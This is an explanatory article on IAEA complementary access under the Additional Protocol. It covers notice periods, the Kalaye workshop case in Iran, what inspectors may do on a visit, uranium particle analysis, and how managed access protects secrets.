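Under the basic agreement, the Director General proposes each inspector to the state, giving details that include the person's name, nationality and qualifications. The state has 30 days to say whether it accepts, and the Agency cannot designate the inspector until the state accepts. Under Article 11 of the Additional Protocol, the state has three months to reject an inspector after the Agency notifies it of the Board's approval. If the state does not respond, it is treated as having accepted the inspector, who is then free to work there. A letter sent by registered mail counts as received after seven days, so a state cannot delay the deadline by leaving it unopened.

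States can still reject individual inspectors, and can ask the Agency to withdraw one they had accepted. The basic agreement, as published by the IAEA, lets the Director General refer repeated refusals to the Board if they would impede inspections. A state that rejected only centrifuge specialists might weaken inspections considerably before its refusals reached the Board, because the remaining inspectors could arrive on time but fail to recognise what they saw.

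As the IAEA points out in its guidance, it cannot surprise a state with a visit if it has to request a visa first. Article 12 gives the state one month to issue a visa after the IAEA requests it. The visa must be valid for at least a year and allow multiple entries and exits, or transit where appropriate. The state must renew it for as long as the inspector remains designated. The basic agreement requires states only to grant visas "as quickly as possible", although the model arrangements that accompany it already call for free multiple-entry visas valid for a year.

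### A two-hour visit

In this example, inspectors are at Ruritania's nuclear research centre to check its research reactor and want to see a workshop elsewhere on the site. The clock times below are invented, but the steps follow the protocol and the IAEA's guidance.

| Time | Agency | National authority | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Inspectors begin a routine inspection at the reactor | An official escorts them | Staff bring out the reactor's records |
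| 10:00 | The lead inspector hands over a written request for the workshop, with reasons and planned activities | The escort confirms that the workshop is on the site and calls head office | Managers learn which building the inspectors want |
| 10:15 | Inspectors carry on at the reactor | Head office sends a second escort, in case the team splits up | Staff look for the keys and make any hazardous work safe |
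| 11:00 | Inspectors get their swabs and instruments ready | The escort raises any limits the state wants on what inspectors see | The safety officer checks radiation levels and finds protective clothing |
| 11:45 | Inspectors walk to the workshop | Both escorts are in place | The safety officer briefs the inspectors |
| 12:00 | Inspectors enter | An escort goes in with them | Staff open rooms and answer questions |

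Much of this has to be arranged in advance. The operator needs to know who holds the keys to every building on the site, including buildings nobody has used for years, and the escort needs the authority to settle problems without waiting for a ministry. The IAEA asks each state for a single point of contact with good lines of communication to the rest of the government.

Article 4 does not entitle the inspectors to guard the workshop or seal its doors between 10:00 and 12:00. If they see a lorry leaving the site, the article gives them no right to stop it.

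### A 24-hour visit to a distant workshop

Under US rules, notice of complementary access to a nuclear licensee's location goes from the IAEA to the State Department and then to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which informs the licensee in writing as soon as possible.

A separate part of the US Code of Federal Regulations covers locations under the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Agency must notify the US government at least 24 hours before its team arrives at the location, and BIS then sends its own written notice. According to BIS, the notice gives the expected start and duration of the visit and the inspectors' names and titles, and asks whether the location consents. If the location does not consent within four hours, BIS seeks an administrative warrant. BIS also has advance teams that help with preparations, but few of their members may be available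 at 24 hours' notice.

Applied to a workshop far from Washington, with invented clock times, these rules might work as follows.

| Time | Agency | National authority | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10:00 | Sends the written request; its inspectors are already in the country | The US government receives it, and the 24 hours begin | Has not yet heard about the visit |
| 11:00 | Inspectors book their onward travel | BIS sends the workshop written notice and asks for consent | Managers call their lawyer |
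| 15:00 | Inspectors are on their way | BIS seeks a warrant if the workshop has not consented | The four hours for giving consent run out |
| 18:00 | Inspectors reach a nearby town | An advance team sets out, if one is available | Staff collect production and shipping records |
| Wednesday 08:00 | Inspectors check their equipment | The advance team helps to identify export-controlled technology | Staff prepare the route and the safety briefing |
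| 10:00 | Inspectors begin the visit | US officials accompany them | Staff open the workshop |

Taking four hours to obtain an operator's consent would fit within a 24-hour notice period but not a two-hour one. A state that needs that consent would have to obtain it beforehand for places on a site, perhaps as a condition of the operator's licence.

The operator in this example gets an hour less warning than the government, and the gap would be wider if the notice took half a day to pass between ministries. The shorter warning makes it somewhat harder for a private firm to cheat without its government's knowledge, but it makes no difference if the government is hiding something, because the officials who receive the notice can warn the workshop immediately.

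### What a state could remove or clean

In two hours, staff could probably carry off documents, computer drives and small containers of uranium. They could also switch off a machine and give it an innocent label. They would have much more trouble removing a hot cell or a set of centrifuges connected by pipes, and any lorries they called in might attract attention while inspectors were on the site.

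With 24 hours' notice, a state hiding nuclear work would have a night without inspectors nearby. A prepared crew could empty a small laboratory and might take away some large equipment too, as Iraq tried to do with its uranium-enrichment magnets in 1991. But foundations, ventilation ducts and heavy electrical supplies would be difficult to remove overnight without leaving obvious damage. Scrubbing the floor would remove some contamination, but the crew could not easily be sure of reaching every crack, and laboratories can identify uranium in particles too small to see.

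A state with months of warning can conceal its work more thoroughly. In May 2003 the Agency asked Iran about a site at Lashkar Ab'ad, where press reports had alleged that enrichment work was under way. Inspectors visited on 12 August and found a laser laboratory, but no activities that appeared directly related to enrichment. In the autumn Iran acknowledged that it had set up a pilot plant for laser enrichment there in 2000 and had run experiments with undeclared uranium metal as recently as the previous winter. By Iran's account, staff had dismantled the equipment in May and taken it to a store at Karaj, along with the uranium metal. Inspectors saw the equipment there on 28 October. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the last of three reports it issued under that title that year, gives the details.

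### The Kalaye Electric workshop

The same three reports cover a Kalaye Electric Company workshop in Tehran, where Iran had moved equipment and altered the building. Iran allowed the visits to the workshop voluntarily. They were not complementary access in the legal sense, because Iran had no Additional Protocol in force in 2003.

In February 2003 the Agency told Iranian officials that it had seen public reports of possible enrichment at the workshop. They replied that the company had made centrifuge components there but had never tested centrifuges with nuclear material. Iran's basic safeguards agreement did not require it to declare a factory that only made components. The Agency asked to visit and take environmental samples anyway, citing Iran's stated policy of transparency. According to the IAEA's June report, Iran at first declined, saying that such visits and sampling were mandatory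 only when an Additional Protocol was in force.

In March, Iran let inspectors into part of the workshop but kept them out of one building, which officials described as a store for which no keys were available. In May inspectors saw the whole workshop but still took no samples. On 5 May the Director General repeated the request to Iran's vice president, and by early June Iran had indicated that it would consider allowing samples during an expert visit that month. In talks from 10 to 13 July, Iranian officials still refused, saying they wanted time to propose a comprehensive solution to all the enrichment questions. After a further exchange of letters, Iran allowed inspectors to take samples during a visit from 9 to 12 August, about five and a half months after the first request.

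By then the workshop had undergone "considerable modification" since the first visit in March, according to the IAEA's August report. Iran said it was turning a storage facility into a laboratory for non-destructive analysis. The IAEA warned that the work might affect the accuracy of its sampling and its ability to check what had gone on there.

The samples nevertheless contained particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declared inventory. The Agency presented the results to Iranian representatives on 16 September. On 21 October Iran admitted in a letter that it had tested centrifuges at the workshop with uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment. It later said the tests had used 1.9 kg of gas missing from two storage cylinders, a loss it had previously blamed on leaking valves. By Iran's account, the tests ran from 1999 to 2002 and enriched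 uranium to 1.2 per cent.

That level was far too low to explain the highly enriched particles. Iran attributed them to contamination on centrifuge components it had bought abroad, and the Agency was still investigating their source in November. The samples showed that Iran's account of the workshop was incomplete, but not that Iran had made highly enriched uranium there. Renovation might still conceal nuclear work at another site. Enough particles survived in this building to raise the question, but nobody outside Iran could say how many had been removed.

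The equipment was harder to trace. In early October Iranian officials told inspectors that they had scrapped all the centrifuges from Kalaye. In fact Iran had stored them elsewhere in Tehran. At the end of the month it showed them to inspectors at Natanz, the site of its new enrichment plants.

Iran accepted the draft text of an Additional Protocol on 10 November, after these visits. By the end of the year it had agreed to apply the protocol's measures pending entry into force, according to the IAEA's safeguards statement for 2003. If a protocol had been in force in February, the Agency could have asked for samples on 24 hours' notice after giving Iran a chance to answer its question, or sooner if it thought delay would defeat the purpose. Inspectors would probably not have found centrifuges running, because Iran had dismantled the test facility at the end of 2002. But they could have sampled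 the workshop before the renovation they noticed in August.

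## What inspectors may do during a visit

A state with an Additional Protocol in force has agreed in advance to a list of activities that inspectors may carry out. The list is in Article 6 of the IAEA's Model Additional Protocol and varies with the kind of place. Iran, by contrast, agreed to visits to the Kalaye workshop one at a time, so inspectors could do only what Iran would accept on the day. The Agency learned more there from uranium particles than from inspectors walking round the building.

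| Activity | Sites and decommissioned places (Article 5.a.(i) and (iii)) | Declared mines and holdings of material (Article 5.a.(ii)) | Other declared locations (Article 5.b) | Any other location the Agency names (Article 5.c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sampling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as the first step |
| Visual observation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the samples leave the question open |
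| Radiation detection and measurement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the samples leave the question open |
| Seals and other tamper-indicating devices | Yes | No | No | No |
| Counting items of nuclear material | No | Yes | No | No |
| Non-destructive measurement and sampling of material | No | Yes | No | No |
| Examination of records | No | Records of the material's quantity, origin and disposition | Production and shipping records relevant to safeguards | No |
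| Other objective measures | If the Board agrees, after consulting the state | If the Board agrees, after consulting the state | If the Board agrees, after consulting the state | If the state agrees, and only after inconclusive samples |

Inspectors have the most options at declared mines and storage sites, where there may be uranium or thorium to count, measure and trace in the records.

As the row on records shows, inspectors may examine production and shipping records at the workshop that makes centrifuge rotor tubes if it is on an industrial estate, but Article 6 gives them no such right if it is in a building on a nuclear site. This is odd, because they need a question or inconsistency to enter the workshop on an industrial estate but not on a site. At Ruritania's enrichment development centre, they could look at the tubes on the shelves, but the Agency could learn how many tubes the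 centre made last year only by asking Ruritania to amplify its declaration. Inspectors who are on the site for a routine inspection can also read the accounting records, but those cover nuclear material, not steel tubes.

### Looking around and measuring radiation

Visual observation mostly means comparing a place with its entry in the declaration. The state must describe the use of each building on a site and, if the use doesn't make them obvious, its contents. If the declaration lists a building as furniture storage, inspectors would want to know why it has heavy power cables, chilled-water pipes or a thick leaded-glass window, which have many possible uses but aren't needed to store furniture.

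Inspectors can also get results on the spot with radiation detectors. A gamma spectrometer measures the energies of gamma rays, which are characteristic of the isotope that emits them, so an inspector can tell uranium from the caesium in a piece of medical equipment. Neutron detectors help inspectors find plutonium. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the hardware for the agency's next hand-held gamma spectrometer is complete and that the agency has awarded a production contract.

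Lead shielding can hide a small amount of uranium from a hand-held detector. A detector also cannot identify a centrifuge rotor that has never held uranium, but an inspector who knows what a rotor looks like might recognise it.

### Seals, drums and records

A seal shows whether someone has opened a container or a door since the inspectors left, though it does not keep anyone out. If a university had disabled a hot cell in a decommissioned laboratory, for example, a seal on the door would let inspectors quickly check on their next visit whether anyone had been inside. The seal must be of a kind specified in the "subsidiary arrangements", the technical documents in which the state and the Agency set out how the measures will work. According to the IAEA, a new passive seal that inspectors can check in place is gradually replacing an older type, so they less often need to send seals back to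 headquarters.

Inspectors may count, measure and sample nuclear material only at declared mines and holdings. If a state declares 36 tonnes of uranium as ore concentrate in 120 drums, inspectors may count the drums, take gamma measurements to check that they contain uranium, and sample the concentrate. The records should show which mine the concentrate came from and where earlier batches went.

These checks are less thorough than an audit. Under Article 2, a state can declare raw uranium without keeping detailed accounts of it, and its figures for some exempted material may be estimates. If inspectors found only 117 drums, the shortfall could be due to theft or a clerical error.

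At locations covered by Article 5.b, inspectors may also examine "safeguards relevant production and shipping records", a phrase that the protocol does not define. It clearly covers a ledger showing how many rotor tubes a workshop made and who received them. But in the earlier example, the inconsistency was that the workshop had bought too much steel, and its managers could argue that the phrase does not cover a steel invoice because it is a purchasing record. The Agency would reply that it cannot interpret the production figures without the invoices. At a research laboratory, which produces and ships little, inspectors may learn almost nothing from these records.

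### Samples first at a location the Agency names

The rules are strictest under Article 5.c, which covers places such as the undeclared port warehouse. On the first visit, inspectors may only collect environmental samples, and they must have the laboratory results before doing anything else.

Inspectors swabbing a warehouse can hardly avoid seeing what is in it, and the protocol does not prohibit this. But at this stage they have no right to ask for a tour or to have a crate opened. Putting sampling first probably made Article 5.c easier for governments to accept, because a swab can reveal uranium but little about a firm's customers or products.

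Sampling first works well if someone has handled uranium in the warehouse. If the Agency suspects that the warehouse holds centrifuge parts that have never touched uranium, the samples will probably be clean whether or not the parts are there. The state could then claim that the clean samples had settled the matter. The Agency would have the better argument, since a test that gives the same result in both cases cannot resolve the question. Article 6 does not specify who decides whether the question remains open, but presumably the secretariat does, since it decides whether there is a question in the first place.

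Laboratory analysis also gives the state time. At Kalaye, the Agency presented the results to Iran about five weeks after the sampling. A similar delay at the warehouse would be long enough to move every crate. The Agency would presumably also have to give at least 24 hours' notice before returning.

### Adding a new technique

Article 6 allows "other objective measures". On sites, at declared holdings and at other declared locations, the Agency can use a new technique if it has been shown to be technically feasible and the Board of Governors has agreed to its use. The Agency must also consult the state, but the text does not require the state's consent. At a location under Article 5.c, however, the state must agree, and the text does not mention the Board. A state could therefore refuse a new instrument at an Article 5.c warehouse even if it would have to accept the same instrument at a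 reactor site.

These rules are tighter than those for ordinary inspections, where the basic safeguards agreement lets the Agency use "other objective methods" of proven feasibility without a separate decision by the Board.

It may be unclear whether a technique is new. The IAEA already uses lasers to map the surfaces of spent-fuel casks in Canada so that inspectors can verify the casks. If inspectors wanted to scan a workshop in three dimensions during complementary access, a cooperative state might treat the scanner as an aid to visual observation, while a less cooperative one could insist that the Board approve it first.

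### What the list leaves out

Article 6 gives inspectors no general right to search files, copy computer drives or read correspondence. Where it allows them to examine records, it limits them to particular kinds. The largest gap is in research, because a project that uses no nuclear material may leave most of its evidence on paper. In a laser laboratory that the state has declared under Article 2, inspectors with a question to resolve could look at the lasers and swab the benches but would have no clear right to read the notebooks.

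The U.S. Code's *Procedures for complementary access* allows inspectors to carry out every activity that Article 6 permits for a location, subject to any warrant and to the government's right to limit access. Unless the protocol requires it, an inspection may not extend to research, patent, personnel or pricing data, to financial data other than production data, or to sales data other than shipment data. The same rule excludes files that a firm keeps to comply with environmental or workplace health rules. Air-monitoring results in those files might show that staff had worked with uranium.

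Article 6 also does not give inspectors the power to compel interviews. The Agency's Statute provides for access to people whose jobs involve safeguarded material or equipment, to the extent relevant to the particular safeguards arrangement, but Article 6 does not list such access. In practice, inspectors can ask the operator's staff what a machine does, and a refusal to answer might well make them more curious. To get a formal answer, the Agency has to ask the state.

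The IAEA's 2016 guidance mentions neither interviews nor photographs in its section on complementary access. The IAEA does expect states to provide "all requested records, reports and other information" needed to meet the objectives of a visit, which goes well beyond the records listed in Article 6. But the guidance has no legal status, so a state that refused to hand over a notebook could cite Article 6's narrower list.

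Photography is less of a problem in the United States, where nuclear licensees must let inspectors photograph what they see. Elsewhere, a state might argue that "visual observation" means only looking. The Agency could answer that a photograph records only what the inspector is already entitled to see. Cameras do create a difficulty when the object in view is secret, and the state can ask for limits on instruments or sampling points under the managed access rules.

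Under the basic agreement, inspectors also may not operate a facility themselves or direct its staff to do so, although they can ask the operator to carry out a particular operation. The protocol carries over the agreement's provisions where they are relevant and compatible, so the same limits should apply during complementary access. For example, an inspector who doubts that a machine is really a dairy centrifuge could ask the operator to demonstrate it.

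### From a cotton swipe to a laboratory

Inside buildings, inspectors take environmental samples mainly by wiping surfaces with cotton cloths called swipes. The technique began in Iraq in the 1990s. According to the IAEA's 2017 article *Swipe Check*, inspectors could not collect conventional samples at a nuclear facility that bombing had destroyed, so they wiped surviving items with cotton towels. The towels picked up uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched, which let the Agency work out much of what Iraq had done there.

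The main danger in sampling is stray uranium, since a speck too small to see can change the result. Agency staff therefore assemble the sampling kits in a clean room, with filtered air and air showers at the entrance. Each kit holds two pairs of latex gloves, six to ten cotton swipes and spare zip-lock bags. Inspectors open the sealed package only at the place they will sample. *Life cycle of a sample*, an infographic by Wagman in the IAEA's Bulletin, shows swipes about ten centimetres across and lists "pre-inspection check samples", which can show whether inspectors brought contamination with them.

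At each sampling point an inspector wipes the surface with several cloths, so a second laboratory can test a duplicate if the first finds something surprising. Each cloth goes into its own bag, and these bags go into a larger one with their paperwork. An inspector then delivers the package by hand, or the Agency ships it by a secure route.

In Seibersdorf, near Vienna, Agency staff screen the swipes for radioactivity and for the main elements present. They also replace the names of the country and the place with a code, so an analyst in France or Brazil does not know whose building the dust came from. The Agency mixes in control samples whose contents it knows, without telling the laboratories which ones they are. These measures protect well against bias and sloppy work, though an analyst who found an unusual mixture of isotopes might guess where it came from.

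The Agency depends heavily on laboratories that belong to governments. Its own laboratory can handle no more than 20 per cent of the environmental samples, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (2024). By August 2025 the network had 26 laboratories qualified to analyse environmental samples, nuclear material samples or both. They were in the European Commission and 13 countries, including China, Russia and the United States. A state that distrusts one of these governments may be somewhat reassured by the involvement of the others, especially if laboratories in rival countries get the same result from duplicate swipes.

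### Bulk analysis and particle analysis

Laboratories can examine a swipe in two ways. In bulk analysis, they process the whole cloth and measure the amount of uranium and plutonium it holds and the average mix of isotopes. In particle analysis, they move the dust onto a small disc, find the particles that contain uranium and measure them one at a time.

The mix of isotopes matters because chemical cleaning does not change it. Natural uranium is about 0.72 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction. A higher share means someone has enriched the uranium, and the protocol defines uranium containing 20 per cent or more uranium-235 as highly enriched. A lower share means the uranium is depleted, left over from enrichment. More than the faintest trace of uranium-236 suggests that the uranium has been in a reactor. The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 indicates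 roughly how long the fuel was in the reactor, because plutonium-240 builds up over time.

An average can hide the very thing that inspectors are looking for. Suppose a swipe picks up 1,000 uranium particles of equal size, of which 999 are natural and one is 90 per cent uranium-235. The average is then

(999 × 0.72 + 1 × 90) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.81 per cent

A bulk measurement would show uranium enriched slightly above the natural level. Particle analysis could find a single highly enriched particle, which would be much harder to explain.

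The laboratory still has to find that speck. If analysts chose 40 of the 1,000 particles at random, they would have a 4 per cent chance of including it. Many laboratories therefore begin with an automated scan by secondary ion mass spectrometry (SIMS), in which a large instrument fires a beam of ions at the disc. The beam knocks atoms off each particle, and magnetic and electric fields sort the charged ones by mass. *The Benefits of LG-SIMS Automated Particle Measurement (APM) Screening Data* explains how the scan gives a rough uranium-235 figure for the particles it finds, so that analysts can choose which to measure more carefully. The Agency's findings must take the careful measurements into account, but the scan also shows how particles are distributed on the sample.

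The review *Secondary Ion Mass Spectral Imaging of Metals and Alloys* (2024) describes a test by Varga and colleagues on samples with particles of various enrichments. They used automatic screening to find around 2,200 uranium particles, which would have been tedious to find by hand, before making more precise measurements.

Romero (2026), in *Single Particle Uranium Analysis by Triple Quadrupole Time of Flight Mass Spectrometry*, writes that particle analysis mainly aims to detect particles that contain uranium and to confirm declared enrichment. The second aim is more relevant to a declared enrichment plant. In a cafeteria or a warehouse, finding any processed uranium may be the important result.

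### One particle in numbers

Consider a spherical particle of the uranium oxide U₃O₈ that is one micrometre across, roughly a fiftieth to a hundredth of the width of a human hair. Its volume is π/6 cubic micrometres, or about 5.2 × 10⁻¹³ cubic centimetres. If the oxide has a density of 8.3 grams per cubic centimetre, then

mass = 5.2 × 10⁻¹³ × 8.3 ≈ 4.3 × 10⁻¹² grams, or 4.3 picograms

About 85 per cent of the mass of U₃O₈ is uranium, so the uranium has a mass of 3.7 picograms. Dividing by 238 grams per mole and multiplying by Avogadro's number, 6.02 × 10²³, gives just over 9 billion uranium atoms. If the uranium is natural, about 67 million of them are uranium-235 and about half a million are uranium-234.

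An inspector's hand-held detector would never pick up the particle's radioactivity, because on average only one of its uranium atoms decays about every four months. A mass spectrometer counts the atoms directly, without waiting for them to decay. Even if it registered only one atom in a hundred, it would count about 670,000 atoms of uranium-235, with a random error of about 0.1 per cent. That is easily precise enough to tell natural uranium from enriched uranium, although other sources of error add to the total.

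In its 2017 article, the IAEA said its machines could detect less than one trillionth of a gram (one picogram) of uranium or plutonium in a sample. The example particle contains nearly four times that much uranium. A U₃O₈ particle with one picogram of uranium would be about 0.65 micrometres across. A particle half as wide has only an eighth as many atoms, which makes rare isotopes difficult to measure well.

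### How quickly results can come back

The five weeks at Kalaye in 2003 are only one example, and measurement takes up a small part of such a delay. The samples also have to travel, go through screening and wait for an instrument, and then Agency analysts have to interpret the results. The IAEA tracks its performance at every stage of collection, transport and analysis to find where it could save time.

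Recent laboratory research concentrates on measurement. *Accurate automatic analysis of individual uranium particles* (2025) demonstrates a method for running SIMS measurements automatically overnight. One obstacle had been that two particles lying close together can look like one. If a particle of natural uranium touches an equally large one with 90 per cent uranium-235, the instrument may measure them as a single particle of about 45 per cent, even though the building never contained such material. An unattended machine could repeat this error many times. The paper combines SIMS with a tiny manipulator that works under an electron microscope. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) also found in 2025 that screening the particles and then using a manipulator removed this mixing and gave accurate results.

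Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States are working on a different instrument, which measures single particles in a very hot plasma. Chasse (2025), in *High-Throughput Isotopic Analysis of Uranium Particles*, reports that it can rapidly distinguish natural, depleted and low-enriched uranium. Faster instruments would shorten the queue and might let the Agency act sooner on a suspicious result, though they would not help much when samples are held up at an airport.

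### What a particle can and cannot prove

A particle shows that a certain kind of uranium reached a surface, but not necessarily that anyone processed it there. It might have arrived on a shoe, a second-hand pump or an imported part, the last of which was Iran's explanation for the highly enriched particles at Kalaye.

The pattern of particles can help decide between such explanations. Suppose Ruritania's pilot plant enriches uranium to up to 5 per cent, and inspectors find a few particles of uranium enriched to 3 per cent near the cafeteria door. Staff probably carried them there. Hundreds of particles enriched to 60 per cent inside a locked workshop would be far more worrying, because nothing in the declaration could have produced them. As Wagman explains, analysts compare the laboratory results with the state's declaration, and a group of Agency specialists then considers the results alongside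 everything else the Agency knows.

Many uranium traces have innocent sources. Natural uranium occurs in soil and rock, and depleted uranium is used as shielding in hospitals and as ballast in some older aircraft. Even highly enriched uranium may come from a research reactor, since a number of them have used it as fuel. A state can often explain a strange result quickly if it has good records of its old laboratories, but if it has lost them, it may look guilty even though it did nothing wrong.

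Knowing the uranium's age would help, and laboratories can sometimes estimate it. Uranium-234 decays into thorium-230 with a half-life of about 245,000 years. Purifying uranium removes the thorium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the uranium was last purified. The measurement is difficult because a particle contains so few thorium atoms. After 20 years, the natural particle in the calculation above would contain only about 28 atoms of thorium-230. A highly enriched particle of the same size, with perhaps 1 per cent uranium-234, would contain about 5,000.

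Laboratory findings fit this arithmetic. *Uranium particle age dating, aggregation, and model age best estimators* (2025) reports that bias and uncertainty are a particular problem for small, young or low-enriched particles. In 2025, the IAEA and some of its partner laboratories were still developing their ability to date particles. Even an exact date would leave some doubt. If a foreign supplier purified the uranium in 1985 and sold a contaminated centrifuge part ten years later, dating the particle would give 1985, not the year the part arrived.

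Sampling also misses work that involves no nuclear material, such as making rotor tubes or designing a weapon on a computer. Inspectors have to find such work by looking around, reading the records they are allowed to see, or following up on outside information.

A clean set of swipes is weaker evidence than a contaminated one. Suppose a building once held uranium, and each of six swipes has an even chance of picking up a trace. If those chances are independent, at least one swipe will pick up a trace about 98 per cent of the time. But they may not be independent. If a crew has replaced the floor and repainted the walls, all six swipes are less likely to pick up anything, and the inspectors may be unable to tell by how much.

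Inspectors carried out complementary access at three undeclared locations in Iran, Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, in 2019 and 2020. According to the IAEA, the samples contained man-made uranium particles, meaning that the uranium had been through some industrial process and was not simply ore dust. The Agency says that Iran impeded its work by trying to sanitise the locations, but enough particles remained to show that processed uranium had reached each place, though not where the rest of it had gone. As the IAEA reported in 2023, the Board of Governors wanted Iran to explain the particles and identify the current location of the nuclear material or the contaminated equipment. The Agency's later assessment drew on all its safeguards information, not only the particles.

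Inspectors may have the legal right to ask for samples at a location where the state has removed so much evidence that too little is left to sample. Iran extensively stripped and levelled Lavisan-Shian, another Iranian location, in 2003 and 2004, and inspectors carried out complementary access there in 2004. According to a 2024 IAEA report, the Agency decided in 2021 that another visit would have no verification value.

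## How managed access protects secrets

Article 7 of the Additional Protocol lets a state ask for managed access, which limits what inspectors see or do during complementary access. A firm might cover a machine with a cloth, for example, or a plant might keep inspectors out of its guard room. But the limits must not stop the Agency from doing what is necessary to provide "credible assurance" that nothing undeclared is at the location, and to resolve any question or inconsistency about the state's declaration.

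According to the text in the NPT Briefing Book, a state may ask for managed access on three grounds:

- to prevent the spread of "proliferation sensitive information", such as the design of a centrifuge
- to meet safety or physical protection requirements, such as keeping people out of a high-radiation area or not revealing where the alarms are
- to protect proprietary or commercially sensitive information, such as a manufacturing method that a competitor would like to copy

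### Who can ask, and how governments chose the grounds

Only the state can request managed access, so a firm with a secret process has to persuade its government to ask, which the government is free not to do. Germany argued in July 1996 that managed access should be mandatory because the protocol extended safeguards into new areas, but the secretariat did not think it right to force states to use it.

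The secretariat's first draft had no article on managed access, since the basic safeguards agreement already offered some protection. Under that agreement, a state can ask for a special material balance area around a commercially sensitive step in a process. Inspectors can then measure the uranium going in and out without studying the step itself. This arrangement doesn't help a laser laboratory that has no nuclear material to measure.

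Rosenthal and colleagues describe how the list of grounds for managed access then grew. The second draft covered safety and commercial secrets. Belgium asked to add physical protection, and Germany asked to add proliferation-sensitive information. Germany cited an agreement from the late 1950s under which it, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands kept centrifuge technology classified. Its concern was reasonable, because an inspector who learned how to build a good centrifuge could spread the knowledge that safeguards are meant to contain.

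Other proposals would have covered "classified" information, "confidential or restricted" information, or national security. The Netherlands objected that a state could label anything classified, and the committee left all of these out of the model. Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues (2009) explain in *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* that the United States added national security to its own protocol.

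The state alone decides which information falls under a permitted ground. Almost any factory has commercially sensitive information, so the commercial ground is very broad in practice. The main restraint on a state is the condition about credible assurance. Managed access also doesn't reduce what the state must declare. A state can hide the thickness of a rotor tube from inspectors, but it still has to report the workshop and the scale of its operations.

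### Telling the Agency in advance

Under Article 7.b, a state may tell the IAEA in its declaration where it might want managed access. The secretariat had wanted declarations to include this information. South Africa called the idea impractical because a state could hardly keep such details up to date for every location. Belgium, Germany and South Korea wanted to drop the provision. The final text makes it optional, but the IAEA's guidance says the agency expects to be told about such places before a visit.

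Advance warning is most useful when inspectors give only two hours' notice of a visit. Rosenthal and colleagues found nothing in the negotiating record about how the two sides would agree on limits in so little time. In the earlier two-hour example, Ruritania's escort raised the subject of limits only an hour before the inspectors entered the research centre's workshop. If Ruritania had flagged the workshop in its declaration, the two sides could have settled the usual restrictions months earlier.

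The Agency can learn from a flag where a state keeps secrets, but many places have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A dishonest state could also flag so many buildings that the Agency would learn little from any one flag.

Under Article 7.c, a state can also use managed access before it has agreed on detailed "subsidiary arrangements" with the Agency. Once either side says that such arrangements are necessary, Article 13 gives them 90 days to agree. The Agency can use its access rights in the meantime, and both sides keep their rights if the talks take longer.

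### What each technique costs the inspectors

Article 7 doesn't list any techniques, but the Chemical Weapons Convention lists some in the part of its Verification Annex on inspections of one member state requested by another. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, contains the text. Most of these techniques would work just as well in a nuclear laboratory.

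**Covering equipment.** A shroud hides the details of a machine but not its size or the pipes and cables that lead to it. Gamma rays pass through cloth, so inspectors can still check for uranium with a detector. But if the object is a rotor that has never held uranium, the shroud can hide all the evidence that matters. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that a covered object is unrelated to the concern that prompted the inspection, for instance by lifting part of the cover.

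Staff can log off computers and switch off displays before inspectors come in. This does little to stop inspectors from learning what a building is for, but it can make it much harder to learn whether a machine is running and how fast, because the display may be the only easy way to tell. The Chemical Weapons Convention's list of managed access measures also includes clearing sensitive papers from offices.

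**Fixed routes.** The IAEA's example of managed access is a route that avoids dangerous areas but still gives inspectors a thorough understanding of the building. They can't see what lies off the route, which is acceptable if the unseen space is a narrow duct full of steam pipes, but not if it is a basement large enough for a laboratory. Inspectors can compare the route with a floor plan to see how much space they have missed.

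**Limits on instruments.** A full gamma-ray measurement of some fuel might reveal its secret composition. An "information barrier" protects the secret by processing the measurement inside a closed device that shows only pass or fail. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010), a joint research programme on checking nuclear disarmament, has worked on such a device. Inspectors who get an unexpected result cannot look at the data to find out why, and they have to trust that nobody has tampered with the device. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lets a state restrict sample analysis to testing for listed chemicals and their breakdown products. This protects a firm's other products, but the restricted analysis would not identify a new poison that wasn't on the list.

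**Choosing only some rooms.** The treaty calls this "random selective access", although inspectors may choose the rooms or buildings themselves. Suppose a building has 20 rooms and the inspectors may enter five. If they have no idea where to look, they have a 25 per cent chance of entering the one room that contains a hidden laboratory. If the hidden work fills four rooms, their chance of entering at least one of them is

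1 − (16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12) ÷ (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 72 per cent

The technique is therefore much better at finding large operations than small ones. Both figures assume that nobody moves equipment between rooms during the visit, so it helps if one inspector stays in the corridor.

If a machine is dangerous or delicate, the operator may want its own staff to take the swipe samples while inspectors watch. Inspectors then have less control over how firmly and how widely the staff wipe, but the sample keeps most of its value if inspectors choose the surface, supply the sealed kit and take the bag away themselves. If the operator also chooses the surface, a clean swipe proves very little, because someone could have scrubbed that spot beforehand.

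In exceptional cases, the Chemical Weapons Convention also allows a state to admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. If only the team's chemist enters a room, the team may learn little about the electronics there.

### Trials and working arrangements

The Agency tested the new measures in field trials before governments finished the protocol. In January 1997 the secretariat told the drafting committee that participating states had flagged sensitive places in advance without difficulty, which had helped avoid unexpected situations. In 34 of 35 cases, it said, inspectors already at a location had reached another place on the site within 15 minutes. Protecting secrets evidently didn't have to slow a visit much. But the secretariat was arguing for these provisions when it reported the results, and governments that volunteer for trials are likely to be cooperative.

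The Idaho National Laboratory, a large US nuclear research centre, prepared for the US protocol with training, tabletop exercises and a mock complementary access visit. In *Lessons Learned at the Idaho National Laboratory for the Entry into Force*, Joe and Hoiland (2009) describe a security plan and good managed access as the last lines of protection if inspectors come. They recommend walking through the area beforehand with its researchers and managers. They found that many groups had to work together, including export-control, counterintelligence and physical security staff. They also found that researchers worried about giving away a competitive advantage.

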